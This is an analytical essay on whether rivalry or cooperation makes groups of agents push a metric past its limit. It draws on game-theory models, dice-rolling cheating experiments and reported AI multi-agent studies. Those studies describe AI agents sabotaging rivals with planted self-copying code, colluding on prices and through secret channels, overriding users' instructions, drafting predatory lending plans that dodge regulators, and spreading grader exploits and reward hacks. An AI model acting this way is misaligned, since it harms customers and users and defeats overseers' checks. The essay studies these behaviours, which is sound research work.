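Sometimes an agent's reward depends on beating the others, as when only the colleague who pours the most water on the office plant gets a bonus. In a standard model of such contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If each unit of effort reduces an agent's payoff by 1, an agent that puts in *x* units has an expected payoff of *Vx*/*X* − *x*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *X* is the total effort.

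If an agent contributes *x* of the group's total effort *X*, another unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². For a prize worth *V*, the agent stops when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. With *n* identical agents, *x* = *X*/*n*, so the total is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Five agents competing for a prize of 20 therefore put in 16 units in total and overshoot a limit of 10. If they chose jointly, they would do as little as possible, because one of them will receive the prize however hard they work.

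Adding agents raises the total effort, from 10 with two agents to 19 with twenty, but the total never reaches the value of the prize. In this model, a prize worth no more than the limit therefore can't cause overshoot. There is less protection against overshoot if small differences in effort have a larger effect on who wins. Suppose the chance of winning depends on each agent's effort raised to a power *r*. For *n* agents, the total is then *r* times as large, as long as *r* is no more than *n*/(*n* − 1). With five agents and *r* = 1.25, the total effort is worth as much as the prize.

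An organisation might want to know whether replacing a team reward with a prize would slow its agents. If contestants have the same costs as the sales agents in the first case, half the square of their effort, five rivals competing for a prize of *V* produce 2√*V* in total. The separate sales agents produce 5 units and collect 25 in rewards, but would produce 10 if they competed for a prize of 25. The cooperating sales agents produce 25 units and collect 125, but would produce only about 22 if they competed for a prize of 125. Replacing the team reward with a prize of the same total value therefore doubles the output of a group that was free-riding and slightly reduces the output of one that was cooperating.

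Competition and cooperation can also combine, since the contestants may themselves be teams. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, which the winning company's agents split equally. Each company has five agents with the same costs as before and its own metric with a limit of 10. If the agents choose separately, each company's total is 5, but if each company's agents choose jointly, its total rises to about 11.2 and both companies overshoot. Competition gives each team a reason to raise its metric, and cooperation within the team removes the free-riding that would have limited the increase. This may describe agents that a company deploys against its rivals better than either pure cooperation or pure competition does.

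In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training language models to win over an audience affects their honesty. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news events. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the version the majority preferred. A second method, which generally won over audiences more effectively, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

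After training, the researchers compared each model with its original version and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. The results for the second training method are below, where gain is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain, percentage points | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
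| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The abstract reports more striking combinations, such as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from about 2.3% of messages to 2.6%. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled for Qwen but fell for Llama. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average,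 but election disinformation didn't, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The experiment is good evidence that training for audience approval can make messages less honest, even when the instructions call for truthfulness, but it is weaker evidence about competition. The two versions in each training comparison came from the same model, so the procedure resembles the best-of-*n* selection described earlier, with *n* = 2. A company with no competitors could train its model on the same audience and get the same result. The experiment didn't include a group that trained on audience approval without competing for it, which it would have needed to isolate the effect of competition.

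### When agents want opposite things

Agents with opposite targets cancel some of one another's pushes, as in the adding model, but their rewards also affect how hard they push. Suppose four agents receive *X* and a fifth receives −*X*, so it gains when the metric falls, and each agent's reward is reduced by half the square of its effort. If they all choose separately, each pushes one unit in its own direction and the metric rises by 3. If the four who want it higher choose jointly, each of them pushes 4 units and the metric rises by 16 − 1 = 15, well over a limit of 10. The opponent offsets a quarter of the others' push when they choose separately, but only a sixteenth when they choose jointly.

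Opponents who are more evenly matched waste more effort. If three agents push the metric up, two push it down, and each side chooses its effort jointly, the metric rises by 9 − 4 = 5 and the agents use 13 units of effort. If all five instead maximised their combined payoff, they would raise the metric by the same amount with 5 units.

A standoff can also hide how hard both sides are pushing. Suppose one agent wants the metric at +10 and another wants it at −10, and each agent's loss is half the square of the metric's distance from its target plus half the square of its own effort. Alone, the first agent would push the metric to 5. Against the other, it pushes 10 units, its opponent pushes 10 the other way, and the metric stays at zero. If the opponent suddenly stops, the metric jumps to 10 before the first agent can adjust, twice as far as if there had never been an opponent. An organisation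 that removes the agents on one side of a dispute should therefore expect the metric to jump toward the other side's target.

Anthropic created this kind of conflict by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about one another at first, but they soon put much of their effort into sabotaging one another and protecting their own versions.

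### When interests only partly overlap

Most agents care partly about their own payoff and partly about the group's. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this mix as a weighted average, with weight α on the agent's own payoff and 1 − α on the group's. In the first two cases, the total is then 25 − 20α for the sales agents and 24/(2 − 0.8α) for the teams that share a customer list.

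| Weight on own payoff (α) | Shared reward: total push (limit 10) | Shared customers: total push (limit 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 25 | 12 |

The sales agents overshoot when they give the group more than a quarter of the weight, whereas the teams with shared customers overshoot when they give it less than half. Telling agents to care about the team can therefore cause overshoot in the first setting and prevent it in the second. Neither effect requires agents to have identical objectives.

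### Applying the cases to a real group

All of these results assume that payoffs follow the metric, not the goal. If the sales agents' reward tracked the goal, it would fall once the total passed 10, and the cooperating group would stop there. The separate agents would still produce only 5, so cooperation would help without causing overshoot. Before asking whether agents compete, it therefore makes sense to check whether their rewards keep rising after results on the goal start to worsen.

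The cases also assume that agents are equally capable, know how the rewards work and respond to them sensibly, though Huynh and colleagues found that language models often don't. Shared discoveries are left out too. A better method that made effort less burdensome would add to the cooperating group's lead in the first case, but it wouldn't tempt a single owner past 12 in the second, where effort is already no burden.

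The limit determines whether a group overshoots, but not which group pushes further. Neither group of sales agents would overshoot a limit of 30, and both would overshoot a limit of 4. Predicting overshoot therefore requires an estimate of the limit as well as the table. The right row in the table depends on what happens to the other agents' payoffs when one agent pushes a little harder. More than one row may fit, because a group can share a reward and a scarce resource at the same time. In that case, the answer depends on how large the gains and losses are at the expected level of effort.

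| Effect of one agent's push on the others | Typical setting | Total if agents choose separately | Total if they choose jointly | Who pushes further | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They gain | Every agent receives the team's total | 5 | 25 | Cooperating group | Do the agents bear the cost of their effort, and do they actually free-ride? |
| They lose because less is left to use | Fishery, customer list, job queue | 20 | 12 | Competing group | Can anyone control the total, and do the agents care about later rounds? |
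| They lose because their chance of winning falls | Prize for the highest score | 16 | Close to 0 | Competing group | Is the prize worth more than the limit, and is each contestant itself a team? |
| Some gain and others lose | Four agents push up and one pushes down | 3 | 15, whether all five or only the four cooperate | Cooperating group or majority | How large is the majority, and could one side suddenly stop? |

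## What rivalry and diverging interests have held back in experiments

The payoff cases assume that agents respond sensibly to their own rewards, but people also care about how they look and whether a partner benefits. Experiments are therefore a better guide to how much diverging interests hold a group back. In most of the experiments on people, participants can earn more by lying about dice rolls. They know this from the start and only have to decide whether to lie. A group pushing a real metric usually has to search for an exploit, and it may not notice when it passes the limit. The dice experiments are good evidence of how willing people are to use an exploit, but weaker evidence of how far a group will push when nobody has marked the limit.

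### Partners who share the proceeds of a lie

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired students in Germany for 20 rounds of a die-rolling game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number too. If the reports matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise both earned nothing. The researchers paid out one round, chosen at random. Honest players would match in one round out of six, or 16.7%. The metric is the amount earned, the goal is an honest report, and a false report is an exploit.

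The 20 pairs who played by these rules reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, 4.9 times the honest rate. (The abstract gives this as 489% higher, but it should be 389%.) The first players also inflated their numbers, reporting an average of 5.02, while honest rolls average 3.5. Other participants played alone or with a different payoff for the second player.

| Who played | What the second player earned | Matches reported |
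|---|---|---|
| Pair with a shared payoff | The matching number | 81.5% |
| Pair | €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| Pair | €1 for any match | 61% |
| Pair | €1 every round, match or not | 41.5% |
| One person rolling twice | The matching number | 55% |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but the other conditions produced significantly fewer matches than the shared payoff. Pairs with a shared payoff made an average of €8.56 a round between them, compared with €2.80 for pairs in which the second player had a fixed €1. Honest pairs with a shared payoff would have averaged €1.16.

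The table doesn't isolate the effect of shared interests, because second players who earned less from a match also had less reason to lie. The conditions where Weisel and Shalvi changed only the first player's payoff are a better test. The second player decides whether the reports match, so a selfish one should have kept matching. Instead, matches fell by about as much as they did when the second player's own payoff changed. Part of the drop may have come from first players who no longer had a reason to report high numbers, which made a match less valuable. The rest of the drop suggests that people are less willing to lie for themselves alone than for themselves and a partner.

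A shared payoff also helped partners coordinate. Half of the 20 second players with a shared payoff reported a match in every round, compared with 15% of those in other pairs and 19% of people who played alone. Five of the 20 had a partner who reported a six every time, and all five matched every time. Of the other 15, five did so. In one pair, both players had reported fours for five rounds. When the first player reported another four, the second reported a six. Both lost the round's earnings, but the second player was probably suggesting that they report higher numbers. Partners in a cooperating group share findings in much the same way.

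None of these conditions made the partners rivals, because neither could gain at the other's expense, even when one earned less than the other or had no stake in a match. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people are more willing to use an exploit when they share a payoff than when their common interest is weaker. It had no competing group, so it doesn't show whether rivals would have lied less or more.

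### How well the result has held up

Weisel and Shalvi repeated part of the experiment with 236 students in the United Kingdom. Pairs with a shared payoff again reported more matches than pairs in which the second player had a fixed payment, and doubling all the payoffs made no difference. Adding £2 to every payoff, so that players earned something even without a match, seemed to reduce lying among pairs with a shared payoff, though the evidence was borderline.

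Wouda and colleagues repeated the shared-payoff condition in 2017 and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wouda and colleagues attributed this partly to their participants having backgrounds in psychological studies, whereas the original participants had backgrounds in economic ones. First studies of an effect also tend to overestimate it. The replication is a reason to expect less lying than 81.5%, but it is little evidence about whether other payoffs would reduce lying, because that requires a comparison between conditions.

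In most of these experiments, researchers infer lying from improbable results. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021, *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*) observed it directly with a camera hidden in the device that rolled the die. Their 30 pairs played 45 rounds face to face, which gave them more reason to worry about their reputations. The pairs lied to produce a match in 31.6% of rounds, compared with 15.3% for 27 people who played alone. Only the second players in the pairs lied significantly more than people playing alone. The number of liars also grew during the game among pairs but not among solo players, so a short trial could underestimate how much a pair will eventually cheat.

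Mokos and colleagues found much less cheating. Each participant took the second player's role, with a computer program as a partner, which the researchers said was a person at another university. The typical participant reported three matches in 20 rounds, about what honesty would produce, and it made no significant difference if the partner reported suspiciously high numbers. Matches rose clearly above chance only when a win also sent money to a charity, and even then the typical participant reported four or five. Some participants may have doubted that their partner was real, and so thought that lying would help nobody.

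The broadest evidence comes from *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 tasks. The researchers, who include Weisel and Shalvi, scored every result from 0% (honesty) to 100% (the most profitable lie possible). The average was about 36%. In the die-rolling game with a shared payoff, pairs reported matches in 52% of rounds, well above the honest rate but well below the first study's figure.

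Leib and colleagues found that groups lied about 10 points less on this scale when members' payoffs differed, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the reported error, the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of 22 points to an increase of 2, so they neither confirm that unequal payoffs restrain lying nor rule out a substantial effect. The unequal payoffs include cases where one member simply earns twice as much as another, which is far from rivalry.

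They also found that groups lied about 17 points less when the money came from other participants or a charity instead of the experimenters, and about 27 points less in field settings than in laboratories. People who push a workplace metric at the expense of patients or pupils may therefore hold back more than students in a dice experiment who take a few euros from a research budget.

### Partners who can cheat each other

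Real accomplices often have a reason to betray one another, and this might stop them from cheating anyone else. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues tested this in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (2024) by changing the die-rolling game. Matching reports still pay each player the number reported. But if the second player reports exactly one less than the first, the second player takes the sum of the two numbers and the first gets nothing. If the first player reports a six, the second earns 6 by matching it and 11 by reporting a five.

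Players could also stay out of a round and collect 2 units. An honest player who entered and met an honest partner would earn only 1.07 on average, so entering makes sense mainly for people who expect some cheating. Purely self-interested players should also stay out. The second player would undercut any number above one, so the first would report a one, and both would earn at most 1.

Most of the 378 students chose to enter. They played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six, and how much they knew about one another varied.

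| What players knew | Chose to enter | First player reported a six | Both reported a six | Second player undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's last report | 84% | 22% | 9% | 37% |
| Partner's last report and identity | 82% | 26% | 12% | 39% |
| Last reports and identities across the group | 94% | 53% | 39% | 31% |

When players knew little about one another, the risk of betrayal limited cheating. First players reported low numbers, second players often undercut them, and the most profitable lie was rare. In the standard game with a shared payoff, Leib and colleagues found double sixes in about 28% of rounds, but the studies had different payoffs and participants, so the comparison is only rough. When all players could see one another's last reports, they could pick partners who had been reporting sixes, and double sixes became more common than in the standard game.

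By chance, the groups with the most information contained more experienced participants, who had already reported more sixes when they rolled alone. The differences remained after Andrighetto and colleagues adjusted for this. First players reported more sixes than they had alone in the groups with public records, and about as many in the other groups. Second players reported fewer sixes than they had alone when information was limited, and about as many when it was public. But counting sixes understates how often second players lied, because those who undercut a six by reporting a five had usually lied too.

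Betrayal also costs the experimenter almost as much as loyalty, since a matched pair of sixes costs 12 units and an undercut six costs 11. Betrayal mostly moves money from one cheat to the other, so the saving comes from first players who expect it and report lower numbers. Similarly, a fake sale stays on record even if the two salespeople behind it quarrel over the commission. Conflict over the proceeds reduces a group's cheating only if it makes members cautious beforehand, and a shared record of everyone's results may remove that caution.

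### Rivals who compete for a prize

Competition for a prize can increase cheating instead. In a 2010 study, Christiane Schwieren and Doris Weichselbaumer gave people mazes to solve and a chance to cheat, and paid them either for each maze solved or according to the result of a contest. Weaker players cheated more in the contest, perhaps because cheating was their only chance of winning. This counts against the claim that rivals overshoot less, since a contest gives the agents least able to raise a metric honestly an extra reason to look for an exploit.

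The economist Edward Lazear pointed out in 1989 that a prize also rewards contestants for making their rivals do worse. He argued that a larger gap between the winner's and loser's pay increases both effort and sabotage, so employers should keep the gap smaller when workers can harm one another.

A simplified version of his model, with made-up numbers, shows how much this slows a group. Two agents compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of lead raises an agent's chance of winning by five percentage points. An agent can gain a unit of lead, worth 5, by raising its own output or lowering its rival's. If *x* units of effort cost *x*²/2, the agent stops at 5 units, where the marginal cost reaches 5. If *s* units of sabotage cost *s*², it stops at 2.5 units for the same reason. Each agent therefore produces 5 and loses 2.5 to its rival's sabotage, so their combined output is 5 instead of the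 10 it would be without sabotage.

Doubling the prize doubles both effort and sabotage, which brings the total back to 10. In this model, sabotage removes half of the push whatever the prize, so agents need a larger prize to reach a limit but can still reach it. If sabotage cost as little as effort, it would cancel the push entirely. Sabotage would probably weaken with more contestants, because harming one rival also helps all the others.

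In a 2010 study, Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm paid people to stuff envelopes and let some of them rate one another's work. A contest increased effort when participants couldn't affect one another's results. When they could, they sabotaged rivals with unfairly low ratings, and people worked less because they expected this. Because rivalry limited effort by corrupting the ratings, an organisation that relied on it for restraint would have lost its best way of telling how much work people had done.

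### AI agents with conflicting orders

The clearest case of rivalry slowing AI agents is the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which three copies of a Claude model had conflicting orders about which language to rewrite a program in. Each copy worked on its own machine, but the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and only one version could be in use at a time. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

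All of the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs repeatedly, disabled one another's accounts and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. Anthropic describes the damage but doesn't quantify it. One agent considered locking the others out because it reasoned that endless fighting would make the live system unusable.

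Runs could end by force, when one agent locked the others out, by passivity, when all but one gave up, in a truce, or without being settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, 98% ended in a truce. Greater capability didn't always make the agents more peaceful, though, since Mythos models often locked the others out before undoing this and negotiating.

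If we treat progress towards each agent's assigned language as its metric, rivalry clearly hindered the agents. It is harder to say how much it slowed them, because the experiment had no comparison with a single agent or with three agents given the same order. The agents also damaged a system that all three were supposed to improve. When a run ended by force, the winner no longer had any opposition, so its metric could jump as it does at the end of a standoff.

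### Interference without rivalry

Agents can also obstruct one another when they share a goal. In another experiment, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent proposed changes to a shared program, and a change counted only once the team merged it into the main version. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposals. The drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

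Telling the agents which roles to fill, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. The choice of model mattered much more. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which left little room for conflict. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

A larger team can achieve more in total even when it merges a smaller share of its work. If every agent proposes ten changes, 10 agents who merge 80% of them complete 80 changes, while 80 agents who merge 20% complete 160. This kind of interference makes each agent less productive, but the group may still push a metric further as it grows. The interference also fades as models improve, so a test with an older model could make a group look safer than it is.

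All of the teams produced poor games, with confusing controls and a pace too fast or too slow for human players. Anthropic didn't reward agents for the number of changes they merged. If it had, the newer teams would have scored well with games that few people would want to play. Better coordination increased the amount of finished work without a matching improvement in the games. We would expect this pattern if cooperation makes overshoot easier, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

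### When rivals stop competing

Conflict can restrain agents only while it lasts, and they often have a reason to end it. The truces in the conflicting-orders experiment were mostly welcome. Agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to decide.

Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament among the three languages and let the one with the best performance win. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' original instructions. The tournament ended the sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to people, using a metric that one contestant had helped choose for its own benefit.

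Pricing agents stopped competing even sooner. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the Bertrand model, the standard model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until they make almost no profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

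Of the AI experiments described here, this one comes closest to the claim about cooperating agents. The sellers had conflicting payoffs, and competition would have held their profits down, but they cooperated instead and raised profits by a method that harms customers. If the people running the market wanted low prices, the agents had pushed profit beyond the point where it served that goal.

Anthropic reports that after it removed every direct channel between the agents, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because fierce competition would also push sellers towards the same price. Collusion differs from competition in how far that price is above cost. Still, agents can use public information to coordinate, so cutting off private messages isn't a reliable way to keep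 them competing.

Cooperation between these agents can also break down without warning. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to one another, and they all adopted the same strategy. They then betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A group of copies may therefore switch between cooperation and conflict all at once.

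In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a way to collude with one partner, either a private channel or secret strategic hints to share. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and the agents were free to refuse. Ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

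These refusals depended on the offer's wording. When the offer mentioned private access but left out the unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Raising ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. The instructions also mattered for some models. When not explicitly told to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, although it still always accepted the channel.

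Zeng and Rudzicz tested what happened after acceptance with four small open models. In one of the games, Liar's Bar, players place cards face down and make a claim about them, which the next player can challenge. The future partners challenged 97.6% of the time before the private channel opened and 30.7% of the time afterwards. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. They bluffed only slightly more, but their average score rose from about 10 points a game to about 32.

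Players in this game restrained one another by checking each other's claims, but allied players stopped checking their partners' claims. Workplaces sometimes rely on the same kind of checking, for example when rival teams review each other's figures. If the reviewers can trade favours, the reviews may stop catching anything even though the teams are still officially competing. We can't tell from the experiment how often agents would form such alliances unprompted, because the researchers supplied the tool and suggested its use. We also can't tell how well larger models would exploit them.

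Many proposed alliances never formed because the partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel every time, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance, and only 3% did for the hints. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 23% and 5%. Both models often picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a partner, and it turned them down. A model that refuses can therefore block collusion that others would join. However, Claude's readiness to accept a neutrally worded offer suggests that this protection would be weaker if the invitation didn't mention unfairness.

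## What AI groups with one shared target have done

Unlike rivals, agents assigned the same target don't need to form an alliance before they cooperate. Several studies from 2026 describe such groups. In nearly all of them, the agents pooled their findings, but few studies gave the agents anything like a shared payoff, which affects what we can learn about cooperation from each one.

### Consultancies and software teams

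In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents that had different roles, communicated and worked towards one goal. They compared each group with a single agent running the same model, on 12 tasks where business results and ethics tend to conflict. The business score is the metric, and the ethics score stands in for the part of the goal that the metric leaves out.

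In ten of the tasks, the agents act as a consultancy. A client might ask for a plan to earn more from consumer lending. The researchers modelled each scenario on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so there is always a profitable answer that regulators have treated as unlawful. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns email one another, and one agent writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the same list of roles and has to imagine the discussion. Language models then grade the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

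The other two tasks involve writing software. One program recommends 50 news articles and is meant to attract as many views as possible, but misinformation tends to get more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. The gap was especially wide in a lending task that Shen and colleagues describe in a blog post about the study. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this was predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling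 them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. Its proposal also included a plan to minimise regulators' scrutiny.

Refusals, which get a perfect ethics score and a poor business score, explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and organisations. On the original seven-point ethics scale, single agents led by 2.92 points, and they still led by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. Human raters also gave the organisations' proposals lower ethics scores, 0.38 compared with 0.72, although the gap was wider in the language-model grader's scores, 0.42 compared with 0.85.

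The researchers concluded from the transcripts that organisations overlooked ethics partly because they split up the work. An agent that only searched the web or projected revenue rarely considered whether the plan was ethical, whereas a single agent worked on the whole problem. The same pattern appeared in the news task, where the single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

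Organisations also ignored agents that objected. When an agent raised an ethical concern, colleagues busy with their own tasks often didn't reply and then left it out of later emails. If an agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it. An objector that withdraws removes its own push but, unlike an opponent in the adding model, doesn't cancel anyone else's. Simple forms of review did not close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the approving agent had built a more balanced system itself.

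The newer Opus 4.5 changed the results a great deal. The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap nearly disappeared, but so did the organisation's business advantage. The newer agents did not get the same extra results ethically. In the news task, single agents and teams running Opus 4.5 were more cautious by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, while two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group.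 GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations were less effective than single agents.

Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different lines of communication, but these changes made little difference. If the gap came from adding up the members' efforts, we would expect larger organisations to go further, so this result fits better with the idea that constraints get lost when agents divide the work.

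The study is good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but it doesn't measure overshoot directly. Its tasks set profit against ethics from the start, with no range in which more profit is harmless, so the results show how much ethics a group gives up for profit but don't identify a limit it passes.

### A wider search for software flaws

Cooperating agents can also push a metric much further without harming the goal. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then accepted only flaws that were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the projects' core code.

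With Mythos Preview, the cooperating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. However, about half of the group's findings came from outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token.

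Much of the group's lead may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found far more than 21 flaws, but they would probably have found many of the same ones repeatedly because they were copies of one model. The cooperating agents could use the forum to avoid this duplication, and they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Even so, this larger group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

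The cooperating group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. Every success counted, unlike in the earlier model of a shared search, so the agents' findings added up.

The arbiter made it hard to raise the total without finding real flaws. If Anthropic had counted every submission, the agents could have raised their score with duplicates and false alarms. The experiment shows that a cooperating group can search more widely, but whether it would overshoot depends on how well someone checks its submissions.

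### An exploit in a shared library

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) describes a group whose grader had a serious flaw. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had instructions to collaborate and could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The system added every accepted proof to the library. The instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced the ban.

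In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems. One agent then discovered that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a conjecture, turning a hard statement into a trivial one that the grader accepted. Twenty-seven minutes later, the group had claimed all 34 remaining problems, working at almost twice the earlier rate, even though the agents had failed to solve these problems honestly.

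The exploit spread because agents who studied the library for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out how these had passed, and saved the method in their own notes. Nine agents cheated readily, and five did so after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left. The metric therefore reached its maximum even though 86 of the 100 agents never used the exploit.

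The objectors outnumbered the cheaters but couldn't stop them. They audited proofs, warned their peers, organised a boycott and sent complaints to an address that nobody was monitoring, but none of this could reopen a problem that a cheater had claimed. The DeepMind researchers argue that such groups need graduated sanctions. Closing the library would also have had a drawback, because the objectors used the same open channels to detect the fraud, as The Indian Express points out.

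What we can learn about cooperation from this case depends on how much the agents competed. They had instructions to collaborate, but the rule for claiming problems made them rivals. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so every claim left fewer problems for the others, as with the sales teams that shared a customer list.

Two of the agents that changed their minds show how shared information and rivalry worked together. One saw from what the agents shared that others' false proofs went unpunished, and concluded that the threat against cheating was a bluff. Another was responding to the race when it watched the problems disappear and wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

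Competing agents would usually have a reason to keep such a discovery secret, which might have slowed the exploit's spread, but the library published it automatically. If the whole group had received credit for each solved problem, the exploit would still have been in the library, but agents would have had less reason to hurry. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. The case is good evidence that shared findings can spread an exploit quickly, but it doesn't show that a shared payoff makes this worse.

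### When an exploit spreads and when it dies out

An exploit doesn't always take over once it enters a shared collection. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether it does. They first trained small open models on programming problems with tests that a program could fool, and the models learned to pass without solving the problems. They then had these models share their work with 14 other models without this training. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

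In the simplest version, a model looked at several of its teammate's passing submissions for other problems before writing its own. In another version, a model whose first attempt failed could see the test results and try again. The table covers some of the larger models when the teammate's exploit was a file that changed how the test reported its results.

| Model | Exploits on first attempt, 3 examples | Exploits on first attempt, 10 examples | Exploits after a failed first attempt, 10 examples |
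|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never used an exploit on its first attempt, but it used one in about a quarter of the cases where that attempt failed. A trial that stops after one attempt could therefore make a group look much safer than it is.

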